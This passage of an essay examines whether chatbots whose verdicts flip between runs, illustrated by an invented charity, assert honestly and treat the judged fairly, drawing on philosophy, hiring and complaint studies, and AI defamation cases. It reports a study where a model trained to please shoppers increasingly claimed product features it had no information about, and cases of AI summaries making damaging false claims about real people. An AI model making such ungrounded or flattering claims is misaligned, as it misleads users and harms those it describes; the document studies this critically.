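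Some philosophers deny that chatbots assert anything, because assertion requires belief and intention. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) replies that we could call a chatbot's output "quasi-assertion" and still learn from it. Whether a sentence passes on knowledge may depend on whether a prior state that carries the information reliably causes it. The verdicts on Harbour Aid do badly by that standard, since the same model state produces both sentences.

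A model can mislead someone even if it has no beliefs. A donor who reads "Harbour Aid is not trustworthy" would ordinarily assume that asking again would give the same answer, but 60% of the time it would give the opposite one. A few words about the mixed evidence could prevent this misunderstanding, which makes leaving them out harder to excuse.

A flat verdict also overstates the model's confidence, if it has any. But stating 60% confidence would not necessarily be honest. Keeling and Street note that researchers distinguish honesty from *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often statements prove right, because a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. "I'm 60% sure" could fit the evidence about Harbour Aid perfectly without describing anything inside the model. Experiments are needed to determine whether models can accurately report how much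 their own verdicts vary.

### Indifference to truth

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshitting from lying. A liar cares what the truth is and tries to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, call this attitude "alethic indifference". Several writers have applied the idea to AI. *The Polite Liar* (2025) surveys some of them, including Sparrow and Flenady, who describe AI text as "speech indifferent to how things really are".

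*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) quantifies the idea with a Bullshit Index, defined as 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation, over many statements, between a model's internal belief in a statement and whether it claims the statement is true. An index of 0 means the model's claims either follow its beliefs exactly or, like a systematic liar's, reverse them exactly. An index near 1 means its claims and beliefs are almost unrelated.

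Sampled verdicts on close cases score badly on this index. Suppose a model gives half of a group of charities a 60% chance of being trustworthy and the other half a 40% chance. If it always states the likelier verdict, the correlation between belief and verdict is 1 and the index is 0. If it samples its verdicts at those same rates, the correlation falls to 0.2 and the index rises to 0.8. For charities at 95% and 5%, sampling gives an index of only 0.1. So a model that samples verdicts in exact proportion to its beliefs can look almost indifferent to them when the cases are close. Keeling and Street's doubts also apply to the index, because Liang and colleagues estimate belief from token probabilities.

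Their experiments also show that a model can be indifferent to the truth without its answers varying. After they trained Llama-3-8b to satisfy users in a simulated shop, the share of answers claiming that a product had a feature the customer wanted rose from 20.9% to 84.5% in cases where the model had no information about that feature. The researchers attribute the change mainly to a weaker link between the model's beliefs and its claims, rather than to worse beliefs. Llama-3-8b is old and small by 2026 standards, but the result shows how a model's answers could become more consistent while depending less on what it believes is true.

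Frankfurt's idea of indifference fits the draw that turns the odds into one verdict on Harbour Aid, because the draw would be the same whether or not the charity deserved trust. It doesn't fit the odds themselves if removing the complaint raises the favourable share from 60% to 95%, since the odds then depend on the evidence.

*What's Wrong with Bullshit* (2024) argues that Frankfurt's account misses bullshit that tracks the truth, such as accurate graphs designed to deceive. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose objection appears in Inside Higher Ed's *A Critique of Pure BS*, pointed out that an honest person may read bullshit, believe it and repeat it. A donor who sincerely passes on a randomly drawn verdict about Harbour Aid would be doing this. Indifference in the speaker is then neither necessary nor sufficient for bullshit. If Cohen is right, a reader should worry less about the model's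 attitude than about whether there are good grounds for the verdict.

### What it takes to assert something

Philosophers have tried to state those grounds as a rule. The best-known proposal is Timothy Williamson's *knowledge norm*, under which one may assert something only if one knows it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, one argument for it is that people can challenge almost any assertion by asking "How do you know?" Another is that a single ticket in a huge lottery is almost certain to lose, yet many people find it wrong to state flatly before the draw that it will lose, apparently because no one knows that. If near-certainty isn't enough for a flat assertion, neither is 60%, so the knowledge norm forbids both verdicts on Harbour Aid.

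Critics find the norm too strict. Weiner holds that an assertion only has to be true, since people properly make predictions they don't know to be correct. Douven requires that the claim be rationally credible, and Kvanvig that the speaker have a justified belief. Lackey requires only that the claim be reasonable to believe, even if the speaker doesn't believe it. Her view is the most useful for a defender of chatbots, because a model without beliefs could satisfy it. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) considers rules of this kind for AI systems and finds no agreement on which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* describes accounts in which the standard changes with context, so that a casual remark about a charity might need less support than advice on a large gift. It also reports Herman Cappelen's doubt that assertion is a distinct kind of act with its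 own norm.

This disagreement matters less for Harbour Aid than one might expect. If the two verdicts contradict each other, at most one is true, and the same evidence can hardly justify one speaker in believing both. Even a very permissive rule that let speakers assert their best guess would allow only the more likely verdict. Allowing the verdict that appears in 40% of samples would require a rule that let speakers assert what they consider less likely, and none of these philosophers proposes one. Contextual accounts could allow both verdicts if "trustworthy" meant different things in different runs, but then each answer should make clear which meaning applies.

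Models seem to follow this kind of rule when they judge other speakers. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." G. E. Moore noticed that such a sentence can be true but is still absurd to assert, because asserting something implies that one believes it. The models mostly judged such sentences odd. Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning on, and by 40 with it off, when the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. When asked what a speaker could say in various situations, the models let her assert what she believed, even when her evidence was against it.

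The same models did not apply this rule consistently when they had to infer a speaker's situation from her words, and they often named Moore's paradox in their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. That would help explain how a model could reject "Harbour Aid is untrustworthy, but I don't believe it" and still produce each half in separate runs.

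### "I think Harbour Aid is untrustworthy"

Adding "I think" weakens a verdict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a retreat from outright assertion, since the speaker no longer claims to know. But it also adds a claim about the speaker. A donor who hears "I think Harbour Aid is untrustworthy" from a friend would assume the friend held this view a minute ago and will hold it a minute from now, unless something changes.

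Philosophers disagree about how strong that view has to be. *Strong belief is ordinary* argues against Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre's influential claim that "believe" and "think" in ordinary English require very little evidence. If their claim is right, a 60% credence might be enough for "I think it's trustworthy", but it would not be enough for "I think it's untrustworthy", the verdict in the other 40 runs.

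A model may have no such view before it answers, as Shanahan and co-authors illustrated with a 20-questions analogy in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a web version of the game that lets students see this for themselves. If the same is true of the verdict on Harbour Aid, "I think" describes a view that the model forms while answering.

Shanahan and co-authors also suggest a test for false statements. A model that makes things up will give widely different answers when a user regenerates the response, whereas one that resembles a sincere but mistaken person will give nearly the same answer each time. The Harbour Aid case falls between the two, because the runs produce only two different verdicts, and both may rest on the same few facts. The test is also limited because the paper concerns raw models, before the training that makes them assistants,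 and they say it is unclear how well their account applies after that training. They also note that a chatbot could commit to an object by writing it down in a hidden monologue. Modern reasoning models can do something similar with a verdict. Once "the complaint is decisive" appears in the reasoning, the rest of that run may follow from it, but the next run starts without it.

The model may still have something like a settled view of the evidence. If nearly all runs cited the same audits and the same complaint and treated the case as close, "The record is mixed, and I lean slightly towards trusting them" would describe a stable feature of the model, while a flat verdict in either direction would not.

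People's verdicts vary too. A friend may trust Harbour Aid on Monday and distrust it on Thursday just because they are tired. Keeling and Street suggest that a person's reported confidence is also only a rough guide to their credence and may vary from one occasion to the next. Models aren't obviously worse, since the Stanford team found that large models were sometimes more consistent than its human participants.

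A friend who wavers about someone can remember Monday's answer on Thursday, notice the conflict and admit to being in two minds. After that, the honest answer is "I keep changing my mind about them", and the friend would be wrong to keep giving flat verdicts. A model that starts each conversation afresh can't correct itself this way, because it has no record of its other answers unless someone supplies one. It may also give opposite verdicts to thousands of people on the same afternoon. A person who did that knowingly would seem dishonest, and the company that runs the model can know that the verdicts conflict.

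### A hedge that flips and a certainty that doesn't

A verdict can flip between runs even when it is hedged. Suppose an AI calls Harbour Aid "probably trustworthy" in 60 runs and "probably not trustworthy" in 40. According to van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony*, a hedge changes what a hearer may reasonably believe and reduces the speaker's responsibility.

A donor who reads "probably not" should hold back rather than conclude that the charity is bad, and has less to complain about if the hedged answer is wrong. But "probably" still means more likely than not, so the two answers can't both accurately report the same state of the model.

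How much this matters depends on how far apart the stated probabilities are. If the favourable runs put the chance that Harbour Aid deserves trust at 55% and the others put it at 45%, every donor learns that the case is close. With a true chance of 60%, these answers average about 0.25 on the squared-error score, almost as good as the 0.24 for always stating 60%. If the runs instead put the chance at 90% and 10%, the average worsens to 0.39, and the hedges do little to warn donors of the uncertainty. A flip between two verdicts close to 50% is nearly harmless, so counting it as a full flip would exaggerate the problem.

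In the opposite case, a model gives a confident verdict that never flips, but has no grounds for it. Suppose it calls a fourth invented charity, which has no public record, untrustworthy in 100 of 100 runs. The flip rate is zero, and on the regeneration test the answer resembles a sincere mistake. Without grounds, though, the verdict fails the knowledge norm and also the weaker norms that require justification or credibility. Hu and colleagues describe a similar failure in surveys on politics and morality, where models answered contested questions with near-zero variation, as if everyone agreed.

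The steady verdict may be the more dangerous one. A donor who asks about Harbour Aid three times has a 72% chance of seeing both verdicts and learning that something is wrong. Asking three times about the unknown charity gives the same answer each time, which will probably make the donor trust it more. Lowering the temperature could make Harbour Aid's verdict just as steady without adding any evidence. To expose an empty verdict, a tester would have to change the prompt, by swapping in another made-up name or adding a set of excellent audits. If the model still answered "untrustworthy" every time, the verdict would not depend on the charity.

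## Is it unfair when a verdict depends on the run?

Quayside Aid is another invented charity. It has the same audits as Harbour Aid and an equally serious complaint against it, and the model also calls it trustworthy in 60% of runs. If a foundation asks about each charity once, both get "trustworthy" 36% of the time and both get "not trustworthy" 16% of the time. In the other 48% of cases they get different verdicts, although their records do not differ.

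The charity with the worse verdict could argue:

1. The two charities are alike in every way that bears on trust.
2. A judge should treat like cases alike.
3. The model gave one charity a good verdict and the other a bad one.
4. The model therefore treated the second charity unfairly.

### Like cases, unlike verdicts

The first premise is true here by assumption. Real organizations rarely match so closely, and someone could usually point to a difference that might justify different verdicts. But the complaint doesn't depend on finding two matching organizations. Harbour Aid is the same organization in both runs, so the same complaint applies whenever its verdict changes on an identical prompt.

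The third premise is ambiguous. The model gave the two charities the same odds before the draw but different verdicts after it, so whether it treated them equally depends on whether you think fairness is about chances or results. Bias is a clearer case. If the model gave Quayside Aid 85% because of its home country, it would treat the two unequally in both senses.

Equal odds lead to more equal outcomes when the AI is asked many times. Suppose two charities each have a 60% chance of a favourable answer. If 1,000 small donors ask about each charity, each gets about 600 favourable answers, and 95% of the time the two totals differ by no more than 43. If one foundation asks once and awards a large grant based on the answer, there are no other answers to offset an unlucky one. The complaint of unfairness is therefore much stronger for a grant or a job shortlist than for a stream of small donations.

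As for the second premise, not everyone has a duty to treat like cases alike. A court does, but a donor who gives to one of two equally good charities because its leaflet arrived first hasn't wronged the other. A chatbot is somewhere in between. It has no official power over charities, but it presents "not trustworthy" as a finding about Quayside Aid rather than as a whim, and readers will probably take it that way.

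Even if all three premises are true, the unequal treatment may not be the problem. Suppose both charities deserve trust, but the model condemns one. That charity can object that its verdict is false without mentioning the other. If the model had condemned both, it would have treated them equally but wronged two charities instead of one. Unequal treatment matters more when the charities compete for the same grant, or when no single verdict is correct and inconsistency is the only possible complaint.

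### Where a verdict decides something

It is hard to trace what happens after a chatbot judges a charity. Better evidence comes from organizations that use scores to sort people.

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had four models score 572 CVs from a public dataset covering 11 occupations, seven times each. The models rated how well each CV fitted a job description, using seven criteria such as required skills and seniority. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol are general language models, while JEV and Laya are "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. For each pool of candidates, the five CVs with the highest average score over the seven runs formed a reference shortlist.

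| Model | Runs in which a CV's "fit" or "not fit" label differed from its usual one | Average share of the reference top five missing from a single run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| JEV | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Laya | 0% | 0% |

An average run left out nearly one of the five candidates with GPT-6.1 Sol and about one and a half with GPT-6 Luna. The labels were far more stable than the shortlists, because a place in the top five can depend on a difference of a point or two between strong candidates. Ties account for part of the shortlist change. The general models gave coarser scores, so several CVs often tied for fifth place, and the measure counts a tied CV as partly missing. An employer with a fixed rule for breaking ties might see somewhat less change.

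Commercial products can have the same problem. For *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, the campaign group Privacy International set up ten identical job listings on each of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and applied to them with ten invented candidates who had the same CV. Both platforms gave the identical CVs different scores, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide whether a candidate was interviewed or rejected. The group could not see inside the software, so it is unclear whether sampling or something else caused the differences.

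Privacy International also found a bias, which is different from run-to-run variance. CVs written by ChatGPT scored higher than human-written ones, even though the ChatGPT CVs left out the names of employers and universities.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) separates the two problems for consumer complaints. Two models, told to keep every fact, rewrote 1,000 complaints from a US government database in 36 styles that varied the writer's apparent age, education, social status and home area. Three AI systems then chose no action, a remedy without money, or money for each version. Older, better-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better, but the gaps in how often each group got money never exceeded half a percentage point. Yet when two versions of the same complaint were compared, one got money and the other did not in 2.6% to 6.3% of pairs.

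Those percentages are larger than they look because the systems rarely awarded money. In one comparison, they awarded it for about 9% of texts. Two random decisions made at that rate would differ only about 16% of the time.

Someone auditing these systems only for gaps between groups would have judged them nearly fair and missed the complainants who lost money because of how they phrased a sentence. When Priest had every complaint rewritten in one plain style before the decision, GPT-4o-mini's gap by education shrank by 94% and its gap by social status by 87%, but individual decisions became no more stable.

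Most of this instability is sensitivity to wording rather than run-to-run variance, and GPT-4o-mini ran at temperature zero. Some rewrites may also have changed the facts. When two other models audited the rewrites, one flagged 3.3% as containing a change that could matter, and the other flagged 11.7%. The instability remained among the rewrites that neither flagged.

An unstable score does less harm if it doesn't sway the person who reads it. Lee, Alvero and colleagues tested this during a real admissions season at a selective US university (*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, 2026). They trained two models on slightly different past data, and the two predicted admission about equally well but placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw the score from one of the models, chosen at random. Showing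 officers the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission on average, even when the two scores were far apart.

This is reassuring about admissions officers, but it may not apply to donors. The officers had essays, recommendation letters and school records, and the university used the score only as a rough guide, with no cut-off. Scores do sway experts in other settings. Lee and colleagues cite research finding that Virginia judges gave longer felony sentences to people with higher risk scores. A donor who asks a chatbot about Harbour Aid may read only the answer. A recruiter who only opens the files of shortlisted candidates can't correct a score that kept someone off the list.

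### Occasion noise

People are inconsistent too. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. They call this variation *occasion noise* when one person judges the same case differently at different times, perhaps because of mood, tiredness or the previous case. Run-to-run variance is the closest equivalent in a model.

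Among a group of human judges, occasion noise is only one of three parts. Some judges are harsher than others across the board (level noise), and judges also differ in which cases they are harsh about (stable pattern noise). The variances add up:

total noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Suppose many human reviewers score Harbour Aid out of 10, and the three parts of the noise in their scores have standard deviations of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6. The total standard deviation is √(0.64 + 0.81 + 0.36), or about 1.35. If one model with a standard deviation of 0.6 between runs replaces all of them, the noise falls by more than half. The model may still be too harsh in general, or too harsh on charities with complaints against them. Such quirks partly offset one another across many reviewers, but a single model's quirk affects everyone who asks, which makes it a bias.

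Kahneman and colleagues argue that noise does harm even when it averages out. If two offenders both deserve five years in prison and one gets three years while the other gets seven, both sentences are wrong even though their average is right. Similarly, an undeserved endorsement of one charity does not make up for an undeserved condemnation of another. They measure overall error as bias squared plus noise squared, so the two count in the same way and reducing either one lowers the error.

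Human inconsistency is therefore a defence of the model's variance only where the model replaces judges who are less consistent than it is. The defence doesn't apply when a donor relies on the model instead of reading Harbour Aid's accounts.

### The case that one arbitrary decision wrongs nobody

An outcome is arbitrary if it depends on something that gives no reason for it, such as which run produced it. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrary treatment is not unfair in itself, as many people assume it is, at least when a single employer or lender is responsible.

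Creel and Hellman first ask what it means to call a decision "arbitrary." It might mean that nobody could predict the decision, that it follows no rule, or that it makes no sense. They think the last reading is the most plausible, and that a decision makes sense if it serves the decision-maker's own aims. A lender with a bad screening tool turns away people who would have repaid, and loses money. But a rejected borrower who complains about this is then claiming that the lender had a duty to the borrower to pursue profit more efficiently. Creel and Hellman see no reason to believe in such a duty.

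They give a similar answer to the demand to treat like cases alike. Two cases are alike only for some purpose. A tall man and a short woman may be equally good at making widgets but not equally good candidates for a men's basketball team. If a company wants the best widget makers and its tool picks only one of the two, the tool is less effective than it could be, which is the same inefficiency complaint they have already rejected.

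They allow exceptions, but they attribute the wrong in those cases to discrimination or a broken promise rather than to arbitrariness. An employer who rejects someone because of race wrongs that person. An employer who announces criteria, lets people rely on them and then uses different ones may also wrong those people.

The argument works well for the donor with the leaflet and less well for the chatbot. A lender who refuses a loan withholds something it was free to withhold, but a model that calls Quayside Aid untrustworthy makes a damaging statement about it. People normally need grounds for such statements, whether or not they owe the subject any benefit. The exception for promises may also apply, because a service that advertises impartial ratings of charities invites charities and donors to rely on its criteria, which do not include a random draw.

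Creel and Hellman change their answer when many decision-makers use the same system. A person whom one employer rejects for a silly reason can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same tool, they will all reject that person for the same reason. Losing access to a whole area of life is a serious harm that needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has no justification, and even a sensible rule might not have a good enough one, so they locate the problem in the uniformity rather than the arbitrariness.

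Their remedy is to add randomness. Imagine 1,000 applicants, ten of whom are well qualified. One model selects nine of the ten and misses Juan, while an equally accurate model misses Alice. If all employers use the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If each decision uses a model picked at random from equally accurate models, both Juan and Alice will sometimes get interviews.

### What happens when one vendor screens everyone

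*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides data on this kind of exclusion, using the records of 3.4 million people who applied for jobs through a single vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. The applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each job, a model turned the results into "recommend" or "do not recommend", and employers were unlikely to consider applicants in the second group. The models were deterministic, so the same gameplay always produced the same result.

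On average the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If decisions at different jobs had been independent, someone who applied for four average jobs would have had about a 3% chance of being rejected from all four. But 10% of people who applied for four jobs were rejected from all of them, as were 4% of those who applied for ten. Jobs differ in how selective they are, so the 3% is only a rough guide, but Bommasani and colleagues adjusted for this and still found that significantly more people were rejected from every job than chance would produce.

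One reason is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so similar models kept judging the same performance. Another is that 42 of the models served more than one company. For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and found that total rejections were about as common as independent decisions would predict.

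They also ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Each got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But an applicant who tried a realistic range of jobs would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

The study can't show that these rejections were mistakes, because Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. Accurate models would also consistently reject someone who really is ill-suited to a type of job. But the data do show that a perfectly repeatable system can shut the same people out again and again, which is the harm that worries Creel and Hellman.

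Varying verdicts protect against this because they make it unlikely that everyone gets the same wrong answer. If ten foundations each ask about a deserving charity with Harbour Aid's split, the chance that all ten get "not trustworthy" is only 0.4¹⁰, or roughly one in 10,000. But an undeserving charity with the same split would pass about six of the ten checks.

### When a lottery is fair

People often accept a random decision as fair. If two patients need the same kidney equally and have waited equally long, many people would draw lots. In the philosopher John Broome's influential explanation, some reasons for giving a person a good are duties owed to that person, which he calls *claims*. He argues that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims call for equal treatment.

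Piller points out in *Treating Broome Fairly* that this makes a lottery only second-best. Perfectly equal treatment would mean giving the kidney to neither patient, which would waste it. A lottery gives the kidney to only one patient, but it at least gives both an equal chance. Broome describes the chance as a "surrogate satisfaction" of the loser's claim.

Claims of different strength call for a weighted lottery. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) give a simple rule in which each person's chance is their claim divided by the total of all claims. If three people with claims of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 want one place, their chances are 40%, 30% and 30%. Always choosing the person with the strongest claim would give the other two no chance, even though their claims are only slightly weaker.

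Jain and colleagues add that scores are uncertain, so an algorithm that always picks the highest scorer keeps making the same mistakes about the same people. Critics of Broome doubt that anyone could calculate the right weights, but Jain and colleagues reply that every allocation method has to rely on uncertain estimates.

Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, uses Broome's theory to criticize cut-offs. A charity that scores 6.9 and one that scores 7.1 have almost equal claims, yet a website that requires a 7 gives the label only to the second. Vredenburgh argues that a lottery could be fairer, especially where the criterion is arbitrary and many decision-makers use it.

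Harbour Aid's 60/40 split is harder to defend than such a lottery because favourable verdicts aren't scarce. There is only one kidney, but the model can call both charities trustworthy. By Broome's standard, giving both the same verdict would be perfectly fair, so there is no need for a second-best. The foundation's money is scarce, and if it has one grant and two equally good applicants, it could reasonably toss a coin. But it would toss the coin after judging the two charities equal, whereas the chatbot's draw decides the judgement itself. The charity that loses that draw is also called untrustworthy, while nobody says that a patient who loses the kidney lottery didn't deserve a kidney.

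The odds are also wrong for a fair lottery, because they don't follow the strength of anyone's claim. A different temperature setting would change Harbour Aid's chances even if its record stayed the same, and nobody chose the odds to be fair to charities. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers on equally good models that disagree, distinguishes randomness that someone deliberately introduces and controls from arbitrariness that nobody controls. It mentions deliberate randomness as a possible cure for uniform decisions, but Harbour Aid's split looks more like uncontrolled arbitrariness.

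Secrecy is a further problem. Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that equal chances beforehand are not enough, and that people who lose out in a random process are owed a reason to accept the result, which must include a true statement that it could easily have gone the other way. Harbour Aid's result could easily have gone the other way, but nobody tells the charity this, so it may never learn that there was a random draw, let alone contest it.

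A fair lottery also has only one draw that counts, whereas anyone can ask a chatbot the same question again. Someone with a grudge against Harbour Aid would need 2.5 attempts on average to get an unfavourable verdict to quote.

Even an open lottery might be unpopular. Singh and Castillo (2026) note in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* that the people affected often dislike randomization. They studied a tool that Catalan prisons use to estimate whether inmates will reoffend, and they propose giving each inmate the lowest risk level assigned by any of a set of similarly accurate models. The equivalent for charities would be to run the prompt ten times and keep the best verdict. But a charity that the model rates as trustworthy in only 10% of runs would then come out as trustworthy 65% of the time. Giving the benefit of the doubt makes sense when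 the state is deciding on someone's freedom, but giving it to charities would be at donors' expense.

### Consistent and still arbitrary

A provider could end the flips by fixing the *seed*, the number from which software generates its random draws. Everyone who asked the same question about Harbour Aid would then get the same answer, as long as nothing else changed. But if 40 in 100 seeds lead to "not trustworthy" and the provider picks one of them, Harbour Aid will get that verdict every time because of a number that has nothing to do with its record. The same seed might give Quayside Aid a favourable verdict, since a different name changes the text and can change the path of the answer. The twins would then still get different verdicts, but permanently.

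Temperature zero requires no choice of seed, but it can also select the verdict that only a minority of sampled runs reach, as in the earlier example where the complaint was the most common opening. The twins would probably get the same verdict, which removes the objection that like cases are treated differently. But that verdict would still depend on which topic most often comes first rather than on the balance of the evidence.

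To tell whether a verdict is arbitrary, one therefore has to ask what would have changed it. If another seed would have reversed the verdict, it depends on the seed, whether the provider draws a new one for each user or keeps the same one for years. Fixing the seed only hides that dependence from people who do nothing more than rerun the prompt.

The decision model Laya never changed a score in seven runs, but a candidate could still miss an interview on every run because of a line that said nothing about the job. When Ul Haq and colleagues added a name or a line about gender, ethnicity or origin to a CV in Laya's top five and changed nothing else, the CV dropped out of the top five between 11.8% and 23.5% of the time. Adding a male, white or North American label or name pushed out 13.7% to 21.6% of CVs, so the effect was not mainly prejudice against one group.

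Developers also make arbitrary choices before a model is finished. Ganesh and colleagues point out that they choose a random seed for training too, and can learn its effect on the model only afterwards. A person's result can therefore depend on which model the developer kept, even though each finished model may give the same result every time. Estimates of how often this matters vary. The two admissions models put most applicants in different tenths, but with ten categories even a small difference in score can count as a disagreement. On the yes-or-no question of whether a prisoner would reoffend, Singh and Castillo found that similarly accurate models agreed about individuals considerably more than in the theoretical worst case.

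### Who gets the unstable verdicts?

Flips would be a greater injustice if they fell mainly on certain groups, which could happen even if the groups' average verdicts were the same. Suppose a model judges 100 large charities and 100 small ones. It calls 60 of the large ones trustworthy on every run and the other 40 on none, while it calls each small one trustworthy on 60% of runs. Both groups are rated trustworthy 60% of the time, so an ordinary check for bias would find no difference. But the flip rate is zero for the large charities and 0.48 for the small ones.

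Research on differences between models gives some reason to expect a pattern like this. Jain and colleagues note that predictions from equally accurate models can vary more for people who are unusual or under-represented in the training data. A small charity is under-represented in almost any collection of text. But this variation comes from training different models, and one model rerun on the same prompt may not behave the same way. A model with no information about a charity could also give the same uninformative verdict every time.

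The evidence from the brand tests is mixed. In Mike Sonders's runs on business software, a few mostly large brands appeared consistently, and the rest appeared in about one answer in seven. A brand that appears in one answer in seven has a flip rate of 0.24, lower than the 0.32 for a brand that appears in 80% of answers. The small brands' main disadvantage was therefore a low chance of being mentioned rather than unstable results.

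There is even less evidence on demographic groups. The seven repeated runs in the CV study used the original CVs, without the added names and labels, so they can't show whether one group's scores vary more than another's. When GPT-6 Luna was rerun on unchanged CVs, 29.6% of the top-five CVs lost their place, compared with 24.5% to 50% after Ul Haq and colleagues added a name or label. Run-to-run variance could therefore account for much of the change seen after adding a name or label. The researchers found no statistically significant effect of group on the scores from either general model, but they warn that this much variance could hide a real effect.

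Bias alone can also make flip rates differ between groups. If prejudice lowers a charity's share of favourable verdicts from 95% to 60%, its flip rate rises from 0.095 to 0.48. Someone who noticed only the instability might try to fix it by lowering the temperature, which would leave the prejudice in place. Testers should therefore compare both the average verdict and the flip rate across groups.

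Even if verdicts on two subjects flip equally often, the flips might do more harm in one case than in the other. Readers have probably heard other opinions of a famous politician and can discount a strange verdict, much as the admissions officers could disregard a score. But they may have nothing to compare with a strange verdict on Quayside Aid.

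## What is owed to the person or organization judged

Harbour Aid can object to a bad verdict without comparing itself to any other charity. It can ask whoever judges it to get the facts right, tell it the judgement and give it a chance to answer, but it can't demand a good verdict. A newspaper that checked the audits and the complaint, called the charity for comment and then printed "not trustworthy" would probably have done everything it owed the charity.

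A charity judged in an article can read the same text as everyone else. But a chatbot writes a new answer for each person who asks, so the charity may never see the answer that cost it a donation. Checking the facts in one answer also doesn't show whether the next answer will get them right.

### Finding out, complaining and getting a correction

Late in 2024, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that former customers said Google searches had turned up a claim that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the company. Wolf River found out about the claim only because these customers explained why they had cancelled, and donors who decide against a charity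 seldom give their reasons.

A charity that runs its own test of the model can be falsely reassured. If Harbour Aid asked three times, it would get three good verdicts 22% of the time, even though 400 of every 1,000 donors would read the opposite verdict. The charity's staff may also get kinder answers than strangers do if the chatbot remembers where they work.

Complaints have the same problem. If Harbour Aid sends the provider a screenshot of a bad verdict, an employee who reruns the question once will get a good verdict 60% of the time, and may close the case. Dated records of repeated searches are better evidence. Two related German publishers had such records when they took Google to court in Munich over its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with search results. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* describes three searches that produced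 similar answers, the last made after the publishers had sent Google a legal warning. A statement that appears in 5% of runs has a one in 8,000 chance of appearing in all three searches.

A correction may also work in some runs and not in others. Suppose the provider's fix lowers the share of verdicts on Harbour Aid that are bad from 40% to 4%. Someone who checked ten times would have about a two in three chance of seeing no bad verdict, yet about 40 of every 1,000 donors who asked would still get one.

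James Keene, a former FBI operative, alleges that Google failed to correct false claims about him for more than a year (Bot Mutiny, *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google*, 2026). He complained in May 2025 about AI Overviews that said he was serving a life sentence, and says Google privately apologized for an unknown error. He alleges that the life sentence claim reappeared in June 2026, and that other Overviews called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. Updates to Google's system could explain some of these changes, but the changes still show why blocking one false sentence may not be enough.

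Journalists often ask the subject of a complaint for a response before they publish. A charity judged by a chatbot can at best post its reply online and hope the chatbot finds it. If only half of the runs that find the complaint also find the reply, half of the donors who read about the complaint will not get the charity's side.

A provider could run the question 100 times for any charity that asks and hand over all the answers. The charity would then know roughly how often it gets each verdict and on what grounds, though not what is seen by users who word the question differently or have saved histories.

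### How a remark can harm without a false fact

Krueger and Osler define gossip as something a speaker tells a hearer about an absent third person. It goes beyond common knowledge, can be true or false, and typically suggests that the person has broken a moral, legal or other norm. They argue that chatbots can gossip in this sense without being conscious or having any motive.

Google's Gemini, for example, wrote that the reporter Kevin Roose's "focus on sensationalism can sometimes overshadow deeper analysis". Roose could hardly prove this false, since "can sometimes" would fit almost any reporter. But an editor who read it after an accurate summary of his career might trust him less, because the accurate part makes the whole answer look well informed.

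An honest bad review can do the same damage, and nobody has a right to be well thought of. The remark about Roose is objectionable because Gemini gave no proof. An answer that listed Harbour Aid's audits and complaint and concluded "not trustworthy" would at least have some grounds. But if the same list leads to "trustworthy" in the next run, the list did not determine the verdict.

Krueger and Osler consider the objection that gossip feels private, whereas a chatbot would tell everyone the same thing about Roose. They reply that companies tailor answers to each user. Run-to-run variance weakens the objection even without tailoring, because two people who ask the same question can get different answers. Roose learned about the hostile answers only when friends and readers sent him screenshots.

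Gossip can also pass from one model to another. AI researchers think the hostility toward Roose spread because other models were trained on articles about his conversation with Bing's chatbot. If a bad verdict came up by chance and a reader posted it online, later models trained on the post might give that verdict more often.

Defamation law covers some harm by implication. The law firm Quinn Emanuel gives the example of Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator. Bing's AI summary described his work, continued with "However", and then gave the prison sentence of Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Each fact was true of one of the men, but joining them made the educator look like a criminal. The court sent the educator's case to arbitration in October 2024, so it may never produce a public ruling.

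### What defamation law requires

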